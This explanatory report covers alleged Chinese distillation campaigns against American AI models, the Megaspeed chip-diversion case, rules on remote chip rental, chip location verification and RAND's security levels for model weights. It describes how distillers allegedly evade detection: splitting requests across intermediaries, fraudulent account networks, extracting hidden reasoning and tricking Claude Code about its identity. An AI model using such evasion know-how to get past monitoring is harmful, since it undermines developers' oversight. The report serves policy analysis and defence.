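Chinese companies and individuals can buy access to blocked American models from resellers known as "transfer stations". Many customers just want help with programming, translation or writing. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions. One operator, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its normal expenses, so it evidently expects developers to keep closing its accounts. Its advertising also names Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, but that is not evidence of what those companies did with the access.

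In one case, Anthropic found a network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation with unrelated requests, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned. A developer that discovers such a network may therefore struggle to distinguish a competitor's requests from those of ordinary users.

Buyers also take risks, because a reseller that forwards their requests may be able to read them, including any confidential code. Some of the traffic also passes over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which are linked to the Chinese state, according to a congressional committee that CNAS cites.

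CNAS thinks selling fraudulent access probably breaks American criminal law, but the sellers are hard to bring to court. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models hosted on Microsoft's cloud. The named defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

Lawful intermediaries can hide a campaign without intending to. To reach more customers, developers such as Anthropic also offer their models through cloud companies. One of these, Amazon, promises customers not to share their prompts and answers with the model's developer. Services such as OpenRouter give programmers one connection to many companies' models and may forward requests under their own credentials rather than the programmer's. If a distiller divides 400,000 similar requests equally among four such routes, each host sees only 100,000, so nobody sees the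 full set.

### What the agencies state and what they show

The US government published its own accusations on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA (which collects foreign signals intelligence), CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work.

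U.S. agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. According to the summary in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), StepFun organised its access around pools of employees' accounts, and Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

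The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models", but at least three of them came out too late to have helped train the original V3 or R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 (SemiAnalysis, *Are Open Models Catching Up*) and R1 in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

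The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek issued a revised R1 in May 2025, the subject of TheZvi's *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, and Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory* lists a V3.2 from the same year. This would explain how newer American models could appear on the list, but not why the agencies date the distillation to "between late 2024 and mid-2025", which ended before Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed. The agencies seem to have merged evidence from different periods or got an end date wrong.

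The error weakens their attack on DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure, which the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. The figure is for the original V3, and of the twelve listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one smaller version were available in time for it. DeepSeek's report says the figure covers the final training run and not the earlier research, so it is a poor measure of what the company spent in any case. The agencies don't estimate what the missing data would have cost.

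Moonshot's list has other oddities. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows commercial use. Anyone can run the model on their own computer and train on its answers without an OpenAI account, so its inclusion is not evidence of unauthorised access. The list also has separate entries for "Nano Banana" and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, which are two names for the same Google image generator, and it includes GPT-3, a 2020 model from which Moonshot would probably have learned little in 2025. Perhaps someone copied the names from a catalogue of models that Moonshot could access, rather than from records of which models' outputs it trained on.

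These mistakes do not clear the companies, but they matter because the lists are the most specific part of the accusation. The lists come with no account records or sample prompts that an outsider could check, possibly because the agencies are protecting secret sources. The agencies also repeat some of what Anthropic had already announced, such as MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours, so their agreement with Anthropic is only partly independent confirmation. American developers have published their own accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, while the public case against StepFun and Z.AI depends more on the agencies' claims.

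SecureWorld notes that the agencies infer that the Chinese government knew about the campaigns and present no direct evidence that it directed them. Knowledge alone would be a weak charge, because Anthropic had made its accusations public in February and any government that followed the news knew about them by September.

### Theft, breach of contract or standard practice

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to support. Toner told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the users they caught had broken their terms, because those users' purpose was to build competing models. If the accounts were fraudulent, the users also deceived the companies about who they were.

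Trade secret theft is harder to establish. As in Linwei Ding's case, the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, which is hard to argue for answers that a company sells to any customer. The claim is stronger for reasoning that the developer hides and a distiller extracts by trickery. Toner adds that if distillation lets a competitor recreate a developer's training data, a court might regard that as acquiring a secret by improper means. Just Security advises against starting with sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, partly because whether a model's answers can be trade secrets is a novel question. It suggests that computer fraud law may fit better, given the fake credentials, but expects prosecutors to have trouble enforcing any charge against people in China.

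According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual property similarly said that American companies lobbied the government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Export controls do not currently help because the Commerce Department does not count a model's answers over an API as a controlled item, according to CNAS.

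Many people in the industry object to describing distillation as attack or theft. According to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026), in *The Distillation Panic*, Lambert calls "distillation attacks" a dangerous term because it groups a training method that every lab uses with fake identities and tricks for extracting hidden reasoning. He worries that this confusion will lead to laws that hurt American companies building on Chinese models. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urging policymakers to distinguish distillation from these deceptive practices, Caixin Global reported. The signatories have commercial reasons to want this. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who trains models, and Meta released a downloadable model in August that it had trained partly by distillation.

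China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless, described distillation as a "normal technical and commercial issue" and said that American companies had distilled many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry also rejected the accusations, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

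The ministry is right that both countries use the technique, but it ignores how each side gets access to the other's models. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, while Anthropic refuses to sell to China at all. In the remarks Xinhua reported, the spokesperson defended distillation in general and did not address the alleged fake accounts, which are the centre of the complaint.

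Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on material from the internet, often without the owners' permission. Just Security concedes that some of this may have been unlawful. That makes the developers less sympathetic, but it does not entitle customers to break their contracts.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The agencies argue that distillation must be central to Chinese development because the campaigns were so large and sophisticated. This does not follow, because the number of answers a company collected is a poor measure of how much they improved its model. Toner thinks distillation helps somewhat but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She points to innovation by Chinese researchers and to other ways of acquiring American knowledge.

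CNAS makes the most careful case that distillation has a large effect. It argues that competitive companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they invested so heavily in something useless. But a company might rationally run a campaign that costs a few million dollars at list prices even for a small improvement. CNAS's other evidence is stronger. A researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. China also has fewer specialist suppliers of training data than the United States, so its developers need another source of good examples. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese research papers that openly discuss imitating Western models' reasoning.

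Properly measuring how much distillation helped a Chinese model would require training the model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS acknowledges that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores cannot settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in mathematics and programming, which are comparatively easy to distill, but that may be because Chinese developers concentrated on the most profitable skills.

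If American companies could stop distillation completely, the newsletter Interconnect expects Chinese developers to suffer a temporary setback, worst for independent labs such as Moonshot, because large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that models built on distillation might not keep their abilities as defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This can be true only of future models, because an existing model keeps the skills it learned from another model even after access to that model is cut off, though its developer may find the next improvement harder.

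### Defences and what they cost honest users

Developers can check customers more carefully before giving them access. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers exploited these routes most often. These checks burden people with little money and few official documents, such as students and founders of month-old companies. They also don't stop a reseller from buying an account from someone who has passed them.

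Developers can detect distillation by looking for patterns across accounts, even when the accounts were opened with purchased identities. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with implausibly heavy use. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. An insurer that analyses claims with a standard prompt in every branch would look similar, and a mistaken suspension could stop its work for days. Detection also requires the developer to analyse what customers write, and some businesses pay a cloud company to prevent that.

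The agencies' most contentious proposal is that developers should secretly give suspected distillers altered answers. These might contain shallower reasoning, a different but still correct route to the result, or changes of style. The proposal applies to requests that a developer has high confidence are malicious (Hsiao 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*). Developers would keep the changes secret because a distiller who knew about them would switch to another account. According to SecureWorld, the agencies say developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

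Even a careful developer will sometimes give worse answers to honest customers by mistake. With 10 million honest customers and an error rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 people would pay for worse answers without knowing it. Distillers might notice before these customers do, since the agencies say that distillers already run quality checks designed to detect countermeasures. Ordinary customers have no such checks, and now have reason to wonder whether a poor answer was intentional.

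The benefit of these defenses may also be small. Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of altering or restricting a model's output and found that most barely harmed the student model. Removing the teacher's written reasoning did the most damage in mathematics, where the student's score was as low as 31.4%. Many American developers already hide this reasoning, but doing so also takes away one way for honest users to check how the model reached its answer.

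Sharing intelligence would let companies recognise a campaign that each of them sees only in part. CNAS proposes a forum where developers, cloud companies and intermediaries exchange digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts without revealing the prompts themselves. Some sharing already happens, but Toner says company lawyers advise limiting it for fear of competition law. A privacy statute that restricts the disclosure of customers' communications creates further doubt. Toner and CNAS want the government to clarify what companies may exchange. One company's error could lead every other provider to turn away an honest customer, so the forum would need to let customers appeal.

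Toner warns that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good by making American products harder to buy and use, or by taking staff away from detecting more dangerous behaviour, such as Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks. She prefers measures, such as sharing intelligence, that help against several kinds of misuse. Her caution is reasonable while nobody knows how much distillation contributes, because the measures would certainly burden customers for an uncertain benefit. CNAS replies that the United States cannot wait for complete information, since AI may soon speed up AI research itself. If so, even a few months' lead would be worth much more than it is today.

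None of these defences punishes the distiller. Just Security argues that Chinese labs will continue as long as they expect large benefits and almost no penalty, and recommends increasing the pressure in stages. The US government would first restrict exports to the named companies, then bar American cloud providers from supplying them with computing for training, and block their property and transactions only if they persisted. China could retaliate by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs, and a company already cut off from American products has less to lose from another ban.

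Export controls on chips limit distillation indirectly, because a company needs chips to train on the answers it has collected. Anthropic presents this as a further reason to enforce the controls. CNAS notes that distillation also saves chips, since the American developer's computers produce the answers. A Chinese company with a limited supply of chips can therefore reserve them for training.

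## Megaspeed and the diversion of Nvidia chips to China

A company that steals or copies a rival's work still needs chips to use it. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, which come mainly from Nvidia.

In December 2026, US prosecutors alleged that Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, had helped get servers with Nvidia chips into China despite those restrictions. They have not charged Megaspeed, which describes its business as legitimate and lawful. Of the four people charged in the case, one has pleaded guilty, one has pleaded not guilty and two are fugitives.

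### Why diversion pays

Export controls create a price gap. A buyer in China who cannot order a chip legally will pay more than the ordinary price, and whoever gets the chip across the border can keep the difference. Let *P* be what a middleman pays for a server, *R* what a buyer in China will pay for it, and *s* the chance that the authorities seize it on the way. The middleman makes money on average when

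(1 − *s*) × *R* > *P*.

If a server costs $300,000 and sells for $450,000 in China (hypothetical prices), smuggling it is profitable as long as the authorities seize less than a third of shipments. Stricter enforcement raises the share seized, but it also makes the chips scarcer in China and so raises their price there. The threat of prison matters more to a middleman within reach of a US court.

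A manufacturer's sales staff can profit from diverted servers without charging a markup, because each one counts as an ordinary sale. Some of the demand comes from Chinese universities that were already on a US blacklist when they bought the chips, as Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

Unlike a file of weights, a server can be in only one building at a time, so an inspector can go there and count.

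### From a gaming subsidiary to a large buyer

Megaspeed began as an inactive subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese video game company, and separated from it in 2023. The US Commerce Department still lists "7Road International" as one of its aliases. The company moved into cloud computing, buying servers, installing them in data centres and renting them out. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia technology. Cloud companies can grow this quickly by borrowing against their customers' contracts, so fast growth alone doesn't prove wrongdoing. But a careful seller would want to know who was paying for such large orders from a new company.

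The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US investigates Nvidia partner Megaspeed over China spy suspicions*, which carries a Reuters report. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

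On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to sell these companies anything covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse it.

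The Commerce Department needed less evidence to list the companies than prosecutors need for a conviction. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, and Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that it did not claim any diversion had occurred. *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (Bonifacic, 2026) notes that the ban covers Nvidia, but Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. The listing matters more for other suppliers and resellers, which had no such policy.

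### What prosecutors allege about the servers

Two weeks later, on 8 December, prosecutors unsealed an indictment describing Megaspeed as a company that "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" while facilitating diversion, according to the Associated Press report in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026).

The indictment extends a March 2026 case against a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and two men from Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a 71-year-old US citizen, co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and led its business development. Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in its Taiwan office. The new defendant is Shuwei Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen. In the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of using his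 companies as a front for orders meant for Megaspeed and customers in China. They also say one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, its announcement of the March charges, describes the alleged route. A company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered servers from Super Micro and falsely declared that it would use them itself. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

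Prosecutors say that after the real servers had left for China, the conspirators filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to pass inspections by Super Micro's compliance staff and the US government. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Sun and another broker loosening labels and serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors accuse the defendants of scheming to divert servers worth that amount. The prosecutors' most specific figure for servers that reached China is at least $510 million worth in about three weeks of April and May 2025. At an assumed price of $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that is 1,700 servers and 13,600 chips, more than six times as many chips as Meta used to train its largest LLaMA model.

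It is unclear how much of this was for Megaspeed. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025, yet Company-1 was still buying in the spring, so the two were probably different businesses. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the indictment and press reports, describes how Liaw allegedly evaded the block. Sun told him that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, Liaw urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly to "catch up the early market share".

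Sun's guilty plea in October 2026 is the strongest evidence that a conspiracy existed. It does not prove that Liaw took part, since a broker who pleads guilty may hope to get a shorter sentence by helping prosecutors against someone more important. The text messages and camera footage are more reliable in that respect because they do not depend on Sun's word. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers declined to comment. Chang and Shao are fugitives.

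Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro either. The company blames "three rogue individuals", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). That phrase is hard to apply to Liaw, a co-founder and board member. If the allegations are true, the compliance department was trying to restrain one of the most powerful people in the company. AP reports that Liaw pressed compliance staff to speed up their review of purchases they had found suspicious.

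### The intelligence allegations about Alice Huang

Unnamed US officials claim that Chinese intelligence recruited Alice Huang. Two sources were more cautious, telling Reuters in November 2026 that the evidence so far suggested she was probably an "asset", someone who shared information, rather than a trained spy. US agencies were still trying to work out her relationship with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Beijing denies the espionage claims, and Reuters could not verify them or reach Huang for comment.

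No US prosecutor has charged Alice Huang. The December indictment refers to an unnamed "Owner-1" of Megaspeed, whom a source identified to Reuters as Huang, but does not accuse her of wrongdoing. Singapore police looked into suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

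Even if she passed information to Chinese intelligence, that would not show that she diverted chips, and a company can divert chips for profit without help from spies. "Asset" is also a loose term that could cover someone who stole designs on instruction or an executive who answered an official's questions about her industry.

The allegation became more serious because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with her. The affair raises the questions of whether she learned confidential information from him, such as plans for unreleased chips, and whether Nvidia checked Megaspeed less carefully because of it. He has said he did not believe she was an intelligence operative, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that he had broken the law. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks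 later, after President Trump intervened.

He told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of it. Nvidia has since delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export control violations. It decided to stop selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the government's request for records, which suggests that the request prompted the decision. Companies that vet their staff for foreign ties may not vet a customer that spends billions in the same way.

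### Smuggling, false declarations and rented chips

Smuggling means physically moving chips into China without the required licence. In a separate case, the Justice Department accuses three men of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*).

A false end-user declaration deceives the seller or the government about who will use the chips. It usually serves to hide smuggling, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, but it can be unlawful even if no chips are smuggled. It may also be easier to prove than smuggling, because investigators need to show that someone knew a document was false but do not have to trace a server to a building in China.

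Chinese companies can rent chips abroad without smuggling them or falsifying documents. A company can send its data and programs to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result, while the chips stay where they are. The company controls the computing, whereas a customer who buys access to a model through a reseller leaves that control with the model's developer. US law long allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in this way, except for some military uses, so having Chinese customers was not evidence that a Singaporean cloud company had committed a crime.

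A rented chip is nearly as bad as a smuggled one for a government that wants to limit China's computing power. The government can later order the data centre to end the rental, but it has no control over a chip in China. Renting is also a risk for the Chinese developer, which has to put its model weights on a foreign company's machines.

### The licence rule on remote use

The US government closed much of this route in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

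Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule covers a Malaysian data centre that rents chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The same applies to customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

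The government also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. American companies operating there can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the transaction. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule took effect on 19 November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported three days earlier that it would take effect after 90 days, but the law firm's account is more reliable because it was written on the day the rule was published.

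A Chinese developer could try to avoid the rule by splitting its work over ten data centres, hoping that none of them provides a "significant" amount. It could also rent through a local reseller with no Chinese parent, so that the data centre's records show only a Thai or Malaysian customer. Splitting the work would slow down the training of a single large model, which is much faster when all the chips are close together. It would matter less for running a finished model or generating training data, since those tasks divide easily.

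The rule also burdens honest companies. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers must wait for a licence, while a nearby American competitor may not have to. Some of its customers could turn to Chinese chips. Jensen Huang has made a similar argument against export controls in general, saying they cost American companies sales and encourage China to develop its own chips. Nvidia profits from every sale that the controls would prevent, but the argument has some merit, particularly where Chinese chips are good enough for the work. However, smugglers' alleged efforts to obtain Nvidia's products suggest that Chinese chips are not good enough for many buyers.

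### Checking buyers and inspecting warehouses

Sellers can prevent some diversion by finding out who owns a buyer, who is paying and where the machines will run. They can also ask for proof that the buyer has enough electricity. A thousand eight-chip servers need about 10 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes, and a front company with a rented warehouse would struggle to show that it had such a supply. But these checks take time, and a supplier that makes them may lose the order to a less careful competitor.

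Super Micro's checks identified Megaspeed as a customer to refuse, but they allegedly failed because a senior executive helped the same buyer return under another company's name. A supplier could guard against this by having compliance staff report to someone with no sales targets, and by sharing the names of refused buyers and their owners with competitors. Nvidia has an advantage because it supplies many server makers and could see similar orders from several of them. But it often sells chips to a manufacturer before anyone knows which customer will get the finished server, and it does not control what that customer does later.

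Inspectors can detect dummy servers by switching machines on, which reveals more than reading serial numbers. If half the servers in a warehouse are dummies, testing ten at random gives a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. If only a tenth are dummies, testing twenty gives an 88% chance. The inspector has to choose the machines, since a dishonest owner would offer the real ones. Testing also needs power and cooling, which a storage warehouse may lack.

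An inspection shows only where the servers are that day. The owner can ship them to China the following week, and US officials need the host government's consent to come back. Frequent visits would help, but visiting every large data centre in Southeast Asia that often would be very expensive.

### Verifying where a chip is

Location verification would let officials or manufacturers check a chip from a distance. Each chip would hold a secret digital key. A trusted server in, say, Singapore would send it a random number, and the chip would sign the number with its key and send it back. Because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, the time *t* between question and answer limits how far away the chip can be:

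distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × *t* / 2.

A response within 10 milliseconds over fibre puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres from Singapore. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to respond. Even a radio signal travelling at the speed of light could cover only 1,500 kilometres and back in 10 milliseconds. A slow response proves little because an overloaded network could also cause it, so the method can show that a chip is outside China but not that it is inside.

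The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some form of location verification. Nvidia objected that August to proposals for tracking and remotely disabling its products. Its security chief, David Reber, argued that back doors and "kill switches" would give hackers and hostile states a way into computers that hospitals, banks and others depend on. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over alleged back doors in one of its chips, and Nvidia denied building any. If foreign customers believe such accusations, Nvidia could lose sales even if its chips have no back doors.

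The objection is much stronger against kill switches than against location checks. A chip can respond to a timed signal without giving anyone the power to turn it off or read its owner's data. Any extra function could still contain a flaw, so independent experts would need to examine the design before it was built into millions of chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that lets customers see where their chips are, which suggests the technical obstacles are manageable. However, the software is optional, and smugglers would not install it.

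A smuggler could also disconnect a chip from the internet so that it never responds. A failure to respond would then have to trigger an inspection, and honest owners who keep their machines offline for security would need another way to account for them. A more skilled attacker might extract the key from a chip and use it to respond from a computer in Singapore while the chip ran in China. Doing this for thousands of chips would be expensive if each had its own well-protected key.

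Rented chips would pass these tests, because they are where their owner says they are. Officials would still have to examine the data centre's customer records to find out who is using the chips.

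## RAND's five security levels and the plan to withstand state attackers

Export controls and location checks restrict the chips on which a thief could run a stolen model. Developers can also make the model harder to steal, and later work on this builds on a framework in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, sorted attackers into five grades and described a security level to match each. A developer at the lowest level, SL1, can probably stop an amateur. A developer at the highest, SL5, could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level.

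### The ways in

RAND sorts 38 attack vectors, the techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, using someone else's credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation. The other four are eavesdropping and other unusual routes to data, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates.

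The recorder at OpenAI, the intrusion through Anthropic's suppliers and the distillation campaigns fall into three categories, and stopping any one of them would still have left a company open to the others. Some attacks are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts estimated how likely each attack was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. They counted an attack as successful if it got the attacker closer to the weights, even without stealing them. They gave a capable criminal group a 60 to 80% chance of success with bribery, and a state's top-priority operation more than 80%. For planting a job candidate, they gave the criminal group at most 20% and the state operation more than 80%. The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers, whose operations seldom become public, so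 the figures for states are the least certain.

### Five grades of attacker, five levels of security

RAND defines each grade of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The table follows RAND's definitions as reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Whom it should stop | People and time | Budget up to |
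|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
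| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

SL1 consists mostly of practices that a competent company already follows. Staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, and the company installs most software updates within two weeks. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers and pays outsiders to test its defences. SL2 should stop a professional hacker who is trying many targets, but not an employee who tries to steal the weights.

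SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. RAND groups them with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although an insider has far less money and starts with access. At this level, the developer conducts screenings every six months of people who can access the weights. Its security team has at least two dozen members or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger.

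At SL4 the developer has to assume that attackers know of software flaws nobody else has found, so it builds its most important protections into hardware. It needs about 100 security staff, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of capable state hackers, and they can veto product decisions. SL5 adds armed guards, physical protection for executives, and a rule that nobody handles the system alone. If the developer loses an encryption key at this level, it loses the data, because any method of recovering keys would also give an attacker a way in.

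SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had an independent 50% chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through 25% of attempts, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. In practice the layers share staff, buildings and suppliers, so one well-placed traitor could weaken several at once.

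RAND's scale rates attackers by how many people and dollars they have, and AI is changing what they can do with the same resources. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources, and proposes a national effort to reach the top level. If ten people with good AI agents can now do what took 100 people in 2024, a developer needs SL4 measures against groups it once expected to stop with SL3 measures.

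### How the main protections work

Each copy of the weights is another target for thieves, so from SL3 upwards a developer keeps them in a small number of central stores. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy, and no more than 20 people can make one. RAND also bars outside services from accessing the weights at SL3, and doubts that a standard cloud service could provide the separation that SL4 requires. A developer like Anthropic, which spreads its computing over several cloud companies, would probably have to negotiate special arrangements with each of them.

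Most people who work with a model never need to read its weights. A narrow interface lets them send in text and get text back, or train the model further, without direct access to the weights. The interface must be designed carefully, because functions that seem harmless can be used to steal the model. A function that returns one chosen weight reveals almost nothing each time, but a program can call it billions of times and reassemble the whole model. RAND noted in 2024 that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives users full access to the weights, so it doesn't provide this protection.

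Two people must approve any change to the code that guards the weights. At SL4 they must also wait, for instance 24 hours, so that an attacker who takes over two employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Requiring two people also forces a dishonest employee to recruit or deceive a colleague, which increases the risk of exposure. But this works only if the second person checks the change, and people sometimes go along with a colleague's odd request. Linwei Ding, for example, got a colleague to scan his badge while he was in China.

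Encryption usually protects a file only in storage or in transit. To run a model, a chip must decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the computer may then be able to read them. Confidential computing confines decryption to a sealed-off part of the chip. The chip creates the key there, never releases it, and runs only code that the developer has inspected and signed. The developer can also verify the chip's identity and software before sending it anything sensitive. A cloud company's technicians could then maintain the machine without being able to read the model. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the most promising next step, but considered the technology for AI chips immature in 2024.

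At SL5, developers train models and do much of their research on a network with no connection to the outside world. Spies can still carry things in or out. RAND cites press reports that a Dutch mole helped get the Stuxnet malware into Iran's nuclear programme. Guards therefore have to watch what people bring in and take out, and staff must inspect the machines regularly, for example every week, for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices.

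### Limits on outgoing data

An attacker may get past all of these protections unnoticed, so RAND also recommends a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If a file has *S* bytes and the connection carries *r* bits a second, copying it out takes

*t* = 8 × *S* / *r* seconds.

A thief could copy a two-terabyte model, which is 16 trillion bits, in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit a second. The slower transfer gives defenders more time to notice the theft, and by the time it finishes, a free model may be as good as the stolen one.

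Hardware should enforce the limit, for example through a cable that cannot carry more, because an intruder who takes over the computers can change a software setting.

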